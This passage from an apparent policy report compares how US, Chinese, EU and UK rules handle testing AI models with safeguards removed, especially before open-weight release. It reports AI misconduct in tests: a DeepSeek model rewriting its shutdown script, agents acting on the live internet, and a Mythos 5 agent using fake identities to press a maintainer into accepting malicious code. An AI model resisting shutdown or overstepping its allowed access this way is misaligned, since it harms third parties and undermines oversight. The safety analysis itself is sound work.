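On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the two-page accord. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

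None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, specifies whether the company should test a model with its safeguards on or off. The accord also says companies should keep their models from breaking into outside systems, as several models had done during tests that year. That danger arises while the developer controls the model, so it differs from the risk that someone else will obtain the model and remove its safeguards. An auditor could treat a safeguards-off test as part of monitoring capabilities. But a company could also satisfy the auditor with well-run filters on its own service and then publish the same model's weights.

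The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House announced five commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

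The commitments do not mention open weights or removable safeguards. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". The minimum standards due in January are the most likely place for a company to add a rule about removing safeguards. OpenAI would have some experience to draw on, because it has already done the relevant kind of test on gpt-oss.

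### Whether federal law overrides the states

Congress could pre-empt both state laws, meaning override them, by passing a federal statute on the same subject. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Trump issued an executive order in 2025 aimed at limiting state AI regulation. But an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. The White House has also proposed a national policy framework that would pre-empt state AI laws and create no new regulator. A July 2026 copy of AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists the framework as not enacted.

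By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. If Congress removed the state duties without replacing them, a company's framework would again be a promise that it could drop, and the accord would not replace those duties.

### What SB 53 would require for the invented model

Suppose the invented model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, its 100 test tasks concern biological weapons, and its developer earns more than $500 million a year. The framework the developer wrote then mostly determines what the developer may do with the weights.

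A cautious developer has promised in its framework to test with safeguards off and not to publish any model that scores above 50. Its model scores 62, so publishing the weights would violate the framework and therefore the law. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is at most 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue, while the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is at least 3%.

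The less cautious developer has promised only to test each model as customers receive it. Its model scores 4, and the developer summarises that result in its transparency report and publishes the weights. It has complied with SB 53 unless its report is misleading. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that knew its model scored 62 with safeguards off but disclosed only the 4 could be in violation, although it could argue that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If it never ran the safeguards-off test, it would have no such score to omit, so SB 53 gives this developer a reason not to run that test.

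The shrewder developer raises its limit from 50 to 65. SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can then see that the developer raised the limit and ask why, but the weights may already be online by then.

A developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish only basic information about a model, such as its supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. It doesn't have to publish a risk assessment. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the act's penalty clause names only large developers.

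The developer, whatever its size, has no duty to tell California when someone removes the safeguards from its published model and posts a copy that scores 62. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Misuse of a downloaded copy normally counts as such an incident only once someone has used the copy to cause a disaster.

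## Chinese frameworks and standards on misuse of open-source models

China's binding rules on generative AI apply to services that companies offer to the public, and the refusal test that supports those rules measures the service as shipped. Official guidance covers published weights in more detail, but it is voluntary. A safety organisation and two AI companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek, wrote the Chinese documents that come closest to requiring a test with safeguards removed.

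### Who issues what

The Cyberspace Administration of China is the country's main regulator of online services. In 2023, it and other departments issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the measures as regulations that directly govern these services, supported by technical documents.

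Many of those technical documents come from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). According to the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions, TC260 is a standards committee, not a regulator, but regulators refer to its specifications when they enforce the rules.

TC260 also publishes the broader AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has revised every September since 2024. The Cyberspace Administration guides this work, but the framework is not law. In an interview carried by the overseas Chinese news site 华侨网, Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge a company (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026), so a company that ignores it may find the regulator harder to satisfy.

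The similarly named Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is a separate document. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. It has no official status, so its influence depends on how far developers choose to use it.

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 2026. A China Daily (2025) headline presented the change as a way to strengthen AI oversight. The law's new article on AI commits the state in general terms to better risk monitoring and assessment, but does not specify which version of a model a developer should assess.

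### Open-source models in TC260's three frameworks

Chinese documents usually call a model "open-source" when its weights are available to download. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) treated such models mainly as a source of inherited faults. A defect in a foundation model may carry over to the products that other companies build on it, a risk that the consultancy Asia Growth Partners also identifies in the text. The framework focuses on businesses that adapt a model in good faith, as in TamperBench's harmless training runs, and says little about people who remove the safeguards on purpose.

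Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, repeated the earlier point about defects and added a warning that open-source foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, this version was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open weights. It describes retraining by an attacker as a danger to society rather than as something for the developer to simulate before release.

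TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states, under the heading of unreliable safety mechanisms, that the safeguards of open-source models "may be removed, weakened or bypassed" (translated from the Chinese) and that no update can repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models because their makers design the safety rules alone, so outsiders can hardly audit those rules and users cannot adjust them. Elsewhere it warns that attackers may alter or steal a model's weights.

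A developer who has read this passage cannot claim that nobody foresaw the problem, but the passage only classifies the risk and does not set out a test. The framework's principles call for grading risks by factors that include the setting in which the AI is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. The factors named there do not include how easily someone can remove the safeguards.

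The countermeasures rely heavily on informing people. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) reports that TC260 wants model providers and open-source communities to draw up shared rules, inform users of the risks and security duties that come with a download, and specify prohibited uses. The paper attributes this to version 2.0 in its text but cites version 3.0 in its bibliography. The interviewer who spoke to Wen also singled out version 3.0's prohibitions on how people download and use open-source models.

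A developer that followed all this advice would warn users that further training can remove the model's refusals, but would not have measured how the model behaves without them. Licence terms that prohibit certain uses are also unlikely to deter someone planning an attack.

China Daily quotes an expert who says version 2.0 also stresses labelling AI-generated content and making it traceable. These measures work for a hosted service, where the provider adds the label. Tse and colleagues note that anyone running the weights locally can leave the label out, and can often remove a marker built into the weights by training the model further.

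Testing of safeguards is still patchy even for models as shipped. Three days after the release of version 3.0, China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quoted Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, as saying that China urgently needed regular, professional testing of safety guardrails, polluted training data and backdoors in open-source components. Another official described a system that combines companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Such a system could include tests of models with their safeguards removed, but someone would first have to specify those tests.

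### The refusal test for public services

The service standard is far more specific. TC260 published a first version in early 2024, which, according to the European standards project SESEC, gave providers a clear benchmark for the security assessment under Article 17 of the Interim Measures. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed. The "T" means it is recommended, not compulsory, but a provider that needs to pass an assessment has good reason to meet it.

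According to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the standard primarily targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society. It supports testing, as well as the official filing and registration of those services. The translators chose "safety" over "security" for a Chinese word that can mean either, because the standard mainly discusses accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse.

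For the refusal test, the provider keeps two banks of questions. One contains questions that the service should refuse and the other contains legitimate questions that it should answer. Tech Jack Solutions gives these figures:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Questions tested | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

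A service can therefore answer no more than 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and refuse no more than 15 of the 300 legitimate ones. The second limit stops a provider from passing with a service that refuses nearly everything.

The sample is large enough to be a useful measure of ordinary behaviour. A service that refused only 90% of forbidden questions would answer about 30 in a random sample of 300, and its chance of answering 15 or fewer would be well below 1%. But a larger sample would not make the test more informative about the weights, because every question goes to a model with its safeguards on.

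The test therefore applies to the service as shipped, which may include filters around the model. The standard includes a keyword library that the provider updates weekly. If a filter blocks a question before it reaches the model, the user still gets a refusal. A provider could presumably pass with a model that refuses few questions and a filter that blocks many, then publish the weights without the filter.

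The standard also has rules on training data, the one kind of safeguard that would stay with published weights. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* describes an October 2023 draft that required providers to blacklist any source of training data with more than 5% illegal or inappropriate content. This rule would exclude a site full of banned material but probably not a virology journal, whose papers are legal and appropriate but may still help someone make a weapon.

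CSET adds that it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release models.

### Evaluations by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is closer in subject to the EU Code, since it covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Its first version appeared in July 2025 and its second in July 2026. It sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. Together, these lines divide models into three zones. A green model can go ahead with routine monitoring, a yellow one needs stronger protections and controlled deployment, and a red one must be put on hold.

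*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) applied the first version of the framework to 18 models, 13 of them with open weights. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

The list of tested models includes only versions released by developers, such as Llama-3.1-405b-instruct and DeepSeek-R1-0528, and no copy retrained to remove its refusals. In biology and chemistry, the testers measured both what a model knew about hazardous subjects and how often it refused to share it. Reporting the two separately would help anyone estimate what a model could do once its refusals were removed. But if a high refusal rate also improves a model's overall rating, Llama gets the same credit for its refusals as Claude,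 even though outsiders can retrain Llama but not Claude, whose weights are closed.

An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 scenarios to make the cyberattack tests harder, and paired AI systems that attack with AI systems that defend to find and patch weaknesses. This better elicitation narrows one gap between testers and attackers, but when a model refuses a harder task, testers still cannot tell whether it could have done it.

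In one published comparison from late November 2026, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The experiment tested for loss of control rather than misuse, and Concordia switched off the provider's filters without retraining the model.

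### A companion framework for open weights

Many protections in the second version of the framework assume that the developer controls access. Tse and colleagues, from Concordia AI and Z.ai, point out that its measures for yellow-zone models consist of checking customers' identities, filtering inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy the model. All three stop working once the model's weights are published. Their own framework, from November 2026, adapts each stage of the assessment to open weights.

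For capability, they want developers to assess what a well-resourced outsider could extract from the model through fine-tuning, rather than just the model as released. They call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a "necessary step for open-weight release", which is slightly stronger wording than the UK institute's description of them as "crucial". They also want developers to cover other attacks, including merging models, deleting parts of them, and editing their weights directly.

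The Chinese frameworks also cover unskilled attackers who download a copy of a model after someone else has removed its safeguards, a problem that NIST's draft only partly solves. They divide attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and advise against assessing any group in isolation.

The release decision depends on the zone. A developer can publish a green-zone model in full, but a model is green only if the risk is acceptable for both the original and its likely modifications, including "uncensored" copies. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by offering an API while evaluating the weights. If a model crosses a red line, the developer does not publish it before re-evaluating it.

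The green-zone rule effectively assumes that safeguards will be removed. The hypothetical model's uncensored copy scores 62, so if the developer keeps the danger line at 50, the model is not green and the weights stay private for now. Tse and colleagues allow safeguards some credit elsewhere, since residual risk depends on whether safety training survives further training. They add that evaluation methods can make safety training look more durable than it is, and that developers should report wider uncertainty about residual risk for open-weight models.

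Another of their proposals fits badly with this. They suggest that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower "as-released" capability than a closed one. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 40, or even to 10, would still miss a model that scores 4 as released. A lower threshold helps with models whose refusals hide little capability, but a safeguards-off test adds least for those models. Measuring the retrained model, as they recommend elsewhere, avoids this problem.

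The thresholds are also loose. Tse and colleagues propose a holistic judgement that weighs the model's abilities, the likely attackers and the setting against society's capacity to absorb harm. Two careful developers could follow this approach and still disagree about whether a score of 62 is acceptable.

Z.ai had already staged one release. In August 2026 it let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues cite this as good practice but do not say whether the evaluations included hostile retraining. It is reasonable to ask, because Anthropic later found that simple techniques often got past the model's safeguards.

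### What companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary AI Safety Commitments through an industry alliance. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models. The promise is general enough that a company could keep it by typing prompts into a chat app, without retraining the weights.

DeepSeek became much more specific on December 3, 2026, when it published a summary of its policy on systemic risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, nearly the same four risks as the EU Code, which DeepSeek has not signed. Releasing a model's weights now requires separate approval from offering the model on the company's website and API. ChinaTechNews also reports that the policy refers to the red-line categories in the framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI,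 so a research document with no legal status now has some influence over a leading developer's releases.

In each risk area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models:

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, mitigations and approval by the ethics committee |
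| L3 | At or above leading closed models | As for L2, with documented evidence of a sufficient margin below the red lines |

Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams including safety, law and product. It can invite outside experts but does not have to. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

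Every model considered for publication must be tested without what TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) calls "service-level safeguards", because users who download the model will not have them. This requirement improves on the service standard.

But switching off DeepSeek's filters leaves the refusal training in place, so the test, as TechNode and ChinaTechNews describe it, doesn't fully measure what a model can do without safeguards. If the invented model's low score comes mostly from its refusals, that score might barely rise above 4 when the filters are off. The model could then look weaker than the best available open model and be placed in L1, even though a retrained copy scores 62 against the open model's 55 and belongs in L2 or higher. DeepSeek could fix this by adding hostile retraining to the test.

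Outsiders may struggle to tell whether the company has done so. It says it will state in each model's documentation which risks it evaluated and why it published the weights. But ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses.

### Why the rules concentrate on services

One explanation is that the authorities wrote the service rules to control what the public reads. The standard's focus on services that can shape opinion supports this, and Conventus Law found that the prohibitions in a draft of the standard generally matched those in China's existing rules on online content. If this explanation is right, a privately run model would concern them little, even if it were very good at biology, because it has no audience.

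Another explanation is industrial policy, since an exemption for open-source AI looks more like a deliberate choice to help developers than an accidental omission. Carnegie Endowment describes the government as generally supportive of open-source models, and TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the first priority in version 3.0. Open weights have helped Chinese companies win users abroad, and a demanding test before publication would slow that down. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* (2025) reports that researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba studied the system and that its exemptions for open-source AI could pose risks without proper monitoring.

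China may also regulate services closely for a practical reason. A regulator can inspect a service, order its provider to fix it, and shut it down if the provider refuses, but it can't do the same with a model file that strangers have copied. This doesn't explain why China lacks a strict test before publication, the only point at which the developer still has full control.

If officials mainly want to control content, the rules on weights may stay light even as models become more dangerous. If they have held back because they thought open models could not yet do serious harm, the rules should tighten as the models become more capable. The frameworks give some support to this second expectation, since their focus moved from inherited defects in 2024 to retraining by criminals in 2025 and removed safeguards in 2026. However, only the guidance has changed. The refusal test still applies to services,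 and the first detailed conditions for publishing weights came from a developer.

### What the service standard would make of the invented model

Suppose the invented model's developer wants to launch it as a public chatbot in China. The service refuses 288 of the 300 forbidden questions (96%) and wrongly refuses 9 of the 300 legitimate ones (3%), so it passes both halves of the refusal test. Neither question bank has to include the dangerous tasks on which the model scores 4 as shipped and 62 with safeguards off, and the developer never has to produce the score with safeguards off.

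The developer then publishes the weights. The standard applies to providers of generative AI services, so the release does not trigger another refusal test. Someone soon posts a copy with the refusals removed. A company that offered that copy to the Chinese public would also be a service provider and would have to meet the standard. The copy would do very well on the legitimate questions, but if it answered 290 of the 300 forbidden ones, it would exceed the limit of 15.

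The standard does not apply to someone who runs the same copy on a private computer, because they offer no service to the public. It also would not apply to the developer if it had published only the weights, without the chatbot. In that case, nobody would have had to test the model on even the 300 forbidden questions.

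## Outside testers' access to versions without safeguards

Before release, usually only the developer can measure what its model does with the safeguards off. Outside testers who want to check the results need a version that answers dangerous questions, and only the developer can supply one.

Refusals distort the results of testers who lack such a version. Suppose the invented model, as shipped, refuses 90 of its 100 test tasks and completes 4 of the other 10. A tester who counts refusals as failures records a score of 4. Leaving out the refused tasks raises the success rate to 40%, which is still below the danger line of 50% and well short of the true 62%. This correction fails because the 10 tasks the model attempted are not a random sample. They are probably the ones that looked most harmless, so the model's success rate on them is a poor guide to how it would do on the other 90.

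The tester could try to defeat the safeguards instead. With a closed model that means jailbreaking, which specialists can do. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems. But few testers have such a team, and jailbreaking leaves them less time to measure. A tester who has the weights can retrain the model, but this may damage it, as some of the TamperBench attacks did, and a damaged model also scores too low. The developer can avoid both problems by training a helpful-only version, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse.

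Outside testers may also know things that the developer does not. NIST warns in its draft that information about some risks, such as biological weapons, may be closely guarded, and that developers may lack the expertise to assess those risks. The AI Security Institute argued in October 2024 that government testers can bring national security knowledge to an evaluation. Testers can make little use of that knowledge if the model's safeguards cause it to refuse their questions.

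### Five kinds of access

| Access | What the tester can do | What may still hide the model's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Send requests as a customer would | Filters, refusals and account bans |
| Service with filters off | Send requests that the filters would have blocked | Refusal training |
| Helpful-only version | Send requests to a version that does not refuse | Gaps in knowledge that an attacker could fill by retraining |
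| Fine-tuning access | Retrain the model through the developer's service | Limits on the training data, and any filters still running |
| The weights | Retrain, edit or merge the model freely | The tester's own budget and skill |

The hypothetical model might score 4 through the public service, 15 with the filters off and 62 in a helpful-only version. The 15 is easy to mistake for the score without any safeguards, because the developer has switched off the filters.

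A helpful-only version is enough for outside testers if the model's only safeguards are refusals and filters, but not if the developer also filtered the training data. With only a helpful-only copy of the invented model trained on filtered data, a tester would find the score of 30, or 44 with the relevant papers, but would miss the 58 it reached after fine-tuning. Outside testers therefore need to be able to retrain any model whose weights the developer plans to publish, because the public will soon be able to do the same.

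### What the EU Code grants before and after release

The EU Code has the most detailed access rules of the documents covered so far. Appendix 3.4 (in the text on the Future of Life Institute's website) requires signatories to give their evaluation teams adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, that access includes the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists".

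The phrase "if it exists" qualifies only the example, the helpful-only version, though a signatory could read it as permission not to make one. Some version always has the fewest mitigations, so the company always has something to provide. It may be a copy saved before refusal training, which might follow instructions poorly, or the finished model with the filters off. A company that never trains a helpful-only version can thus meet the access rule with a poorer substitute, although it still has to meet the Code's separate standard for elicitation.

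Testers also need time and computing power. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum for most risks and methods. Signatories must provide enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find and fix refusals. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the usual caps on computing power changes the capability that testers measure.

Appendix 3.5 extends all this to independent outsiders, who must evaluate the model as part of the full assessment before release. It has two exceptions. A signatory can do without outsiders if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment, or if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The invented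 model is too capable for the first exception, and its developer would struggle to use the second because several organisations already do this work.

After release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest mitigations. Because the two versions must correspond, a company can't offer an old helpful-only version of a weaker model instead. The same exception for similarly safe models applies.

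The measure also bars a signatory from training on evaluators' test data without permission or retaliating against them for publishing, provided the evaluators follow certain rules of conduct. The signatory's disclosure procedure can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless disclosure would materially increase the risk or a similarly exceptional reason applies.

Companies can provide this access through an API, on their own hardware, on the evaluator's premises or by publishing the weights. A developer that publishes the weights of its shipped model gives evaluators access to that version. If it also keeps a helpful-only version, the measure seems to require access to that version too. For an open-weight model, the tests under Appendix 3.5 matter far more, because anything evaluators learn at this stage comes too late to affect the decision to publish.

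The AI Office can check what outside evaluators received. The Model Report must describe their access and resources, or the evaluators can send that information to the office directly. The report must also include any available reports by the evaluators, subject to confidentiality. If the company used no outside evaluators, it must justify that decision.

The report must also contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the model refused 90% of the tasks, the chance that five independent samples contain no refusal is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If it refused only 20%, the chance is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The AI Office therefore has good reason to use its right to ask for more samples.

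### Whether the AI Office can demand a version itself

The Code's access rules are for evaluation teams and independent evaluators. The AI Office's power is separate and comes from Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can fine a provider that does not grant access.

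Article 92 does not mention safeguards or helpful-only versions. The Commission could reasonably argue that a helpful-only version is a form of the same model, and that it cannot investigate a risk of misuse by testing refusals. So it can probably demand such a version where one exists. Its power to make a company train one is less clear. The Commission might instead ask for fine-tuning access or the weights and have its experts remove the refusals, but a provider could dispute whether "technical means" covers either kind of access.

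The Commission has to decide to open an evaluation and give reasons for its request, so none of this is an automatic check before release. Once the weights are public, the office can download them without permission.

### What companies give the British and American institutes

In the United States and Britain, outside testers need the developer's agreement to get access. Practice 6.4 of NIST's draft suggests that developers give vetted researchers access, but the guidance is voluntary and gives researchers no right to any particular version. Elsewhere in the draft, NIST supports a community of outside evaluators and auditors who would hold developers accountable, and refers them to developers' records. An auditor hired under the White House Accord would also have to negotiate for a version without safeguards.

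In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced in August that Anthropic and OpenAI would each provide major new models before and after public release. The institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, publishing the results in November and December respectively. The British institute's publications list describes both as tests before deployment but doesn't specify which versions were tested or how long the testers had them.

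The US government has since become more explicit about which versions of models it tests. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined the companies with agreements. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This confirms that such access is routine for the US government, though developers may not always provide it, and a model with reduced safeguards may still refuse requests.

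Britain has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the AI Security Institute (AISI), which also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. In November 2025 AISI published alignment tests of several Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. In 2026 it tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. AISI has since said that switching off developers' cyber filters is standard in its hacking tests, so the filters were probably off for these two models. Switching them off would not have removed any refusals the models had learned in training.

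None of these announcements compares scores with and without safeguards, so the public cannot tell how much difference the special access made. The EU's Model Report must compare risk with and without safeguards, but it goes to the AI Office rather than the public.

How long testers get access is also mostly unknown. Even the 30-day maximum under President Trump's June 2026 order is about 21 business days, barely more than the Code's 20.

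Access that depends on agreement can also stop. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. The request covered models launched on September 22, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. A senior US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. After a launch, AISI can use the public service like any customer, but it still needs the company's help to switch off the filters.

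Such requests have not ended the institute's early access altogether. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, still reports findings from the institute's testing before deployment. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are also expanding their use of private outside evaluators, amid doubts about the evaluators' independence. Those doubts are natural when a company can choose who gets a helpful-only version, since a tester who publishes an unwelcome result may fear losing access to the next one.

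### What happened in the UK institute's cyber tests

The strongest evidence that these versions are dangerous to hand out comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI). In late July 2026, AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models while comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent practises hacking. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

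| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. It found no resulting harm to anyone, but concluded that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

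The only missing safeguards AISI mentions are the filters, and it does not describe either model as a helpful-only version. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol the same way. That model's two actions involved setting up outside accounts and services to try to reach the simulated network. The incident is therefore evidence about a service with its filters off, and only indirectly about versions with no refusal training.

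AISI did not report matching runs with the filters on, so it is also hard to know how much their absence contributed. The filters might have blocked the malicious code, but they might also have blocked the exercise itself, since the agents' assigned task was to hack into a network. AISI accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, and names several other causes. The agents had open internet access and no instructions about how to use it. Some misconfigured prompts led the agent to believe wrongly that the task had no permitted solution. Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened.

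The model's judgement was also part of the problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree. Switching off filters did not create this tendency, although filters may restrain it.

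AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes AISI had made by October 1: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a reassessment of how it designs tests and their environments. AISI then resumed most of its testing. All three changes concern the environment in which the model runs, and AISI did not list giving up versions with reduced safeguards among them.

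### Whether the danger justifies withholding them

A company might worry that if it gives a tester a version without safeguards, a thief could steal it, the tester could misuse it, or the model could do damage by itself during the test. The incidents of 2026 are evidence for the last of these. Theft is a serious worry mainly when the tester holds a copy of the weights, because a tester who works through an API has no copy that could be stolen. A thief who took a helpful-only copy would not need to remove the refusals.

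The EU Code addresses the first two worries by requiring outside evaluators to have security protocols and by telling signatories to protect the model during tests that need deeper access. After release, a signatory can also limit the version with the fewest mitigations to fewer evaluators, select them by stricter criteria, and apply stricter security measures.

Each additional tester adds another chance for something to go wrong. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told the models in one exercise that they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the environment and they did. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October, after the summer's incidents had become public, during an outside evaluation involving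 the company Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data.

Keeping the tests inside the company would not have prevented this kind of accident. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the models in OpenAI's own incident included a research prototype with reduced cyber refusals, and that the company had left out its production classifiers to measure maximum capability. A developer that tests thoroughly has to run a version without safeguards somewhere. Excluding outsiders means such versions run in fewer places, but it also removes the only independent check on the result.

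The companies have not concluded that outside testing should end. OpenAI announced a review of how it assesses requests for internet access and for lowered safeguards, and said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks", according to the radio station WDEZ. Such a pause is reasonable if releases wait too; otherwise, new models reach the public with less outside scrutiny than before.

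The danger also depends on what the tester is measuring. An agent in a hacking test runs programs for hours and may need tools from the internet. A model answering written questions about virology needs neither, so a helpful-only version is much less likely to do damage by itself in that test. Hacking tests can often run offline too. In September AISI used simulations to study supply-chain attacks like the one in July, and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted them more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model may behave differently in a simulation if it believes that no real people are involved, but Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour there as important evidence.

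The case for withholding an unguarded version is weakest when the developer plans to publish the weights. If the invented model's developer refuses to let an outside team retrain it during the 20 business days before publication, it keeps an unguarded version from a few vetted people for only four weeks, after which anyone can make one. But if the developer had allowed the retraining and cancelled the release after the team found the 62, the team would have had access to a dangerous model that nobody else could get. The developer can prepare for that outcome by having the team retrain the model on the developer's hardware, so that no copy of the weights leaves the company.

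## Whether closed models must be assessed as if their weights were stolen

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can remove its safeguards just as someone who downloads an open-weight model can. The risk from a closed model therefore includes misuse of a stolen copy as well as misuse through the service.

One way to account for the risk of theft is to assume that somebody will steal the weights, and to assess every closed model as if its developer were about to publish them. Another is to require enough security to make theft unlikely, and then let the developer count its safeguards in the risk assessment. NIST's draft and the EU Code both require security rather than assuming theft, but neither specifies how unlikely theft has to be.

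### When theft is the larger part of the risk

A simple formula shows how much theft matters:

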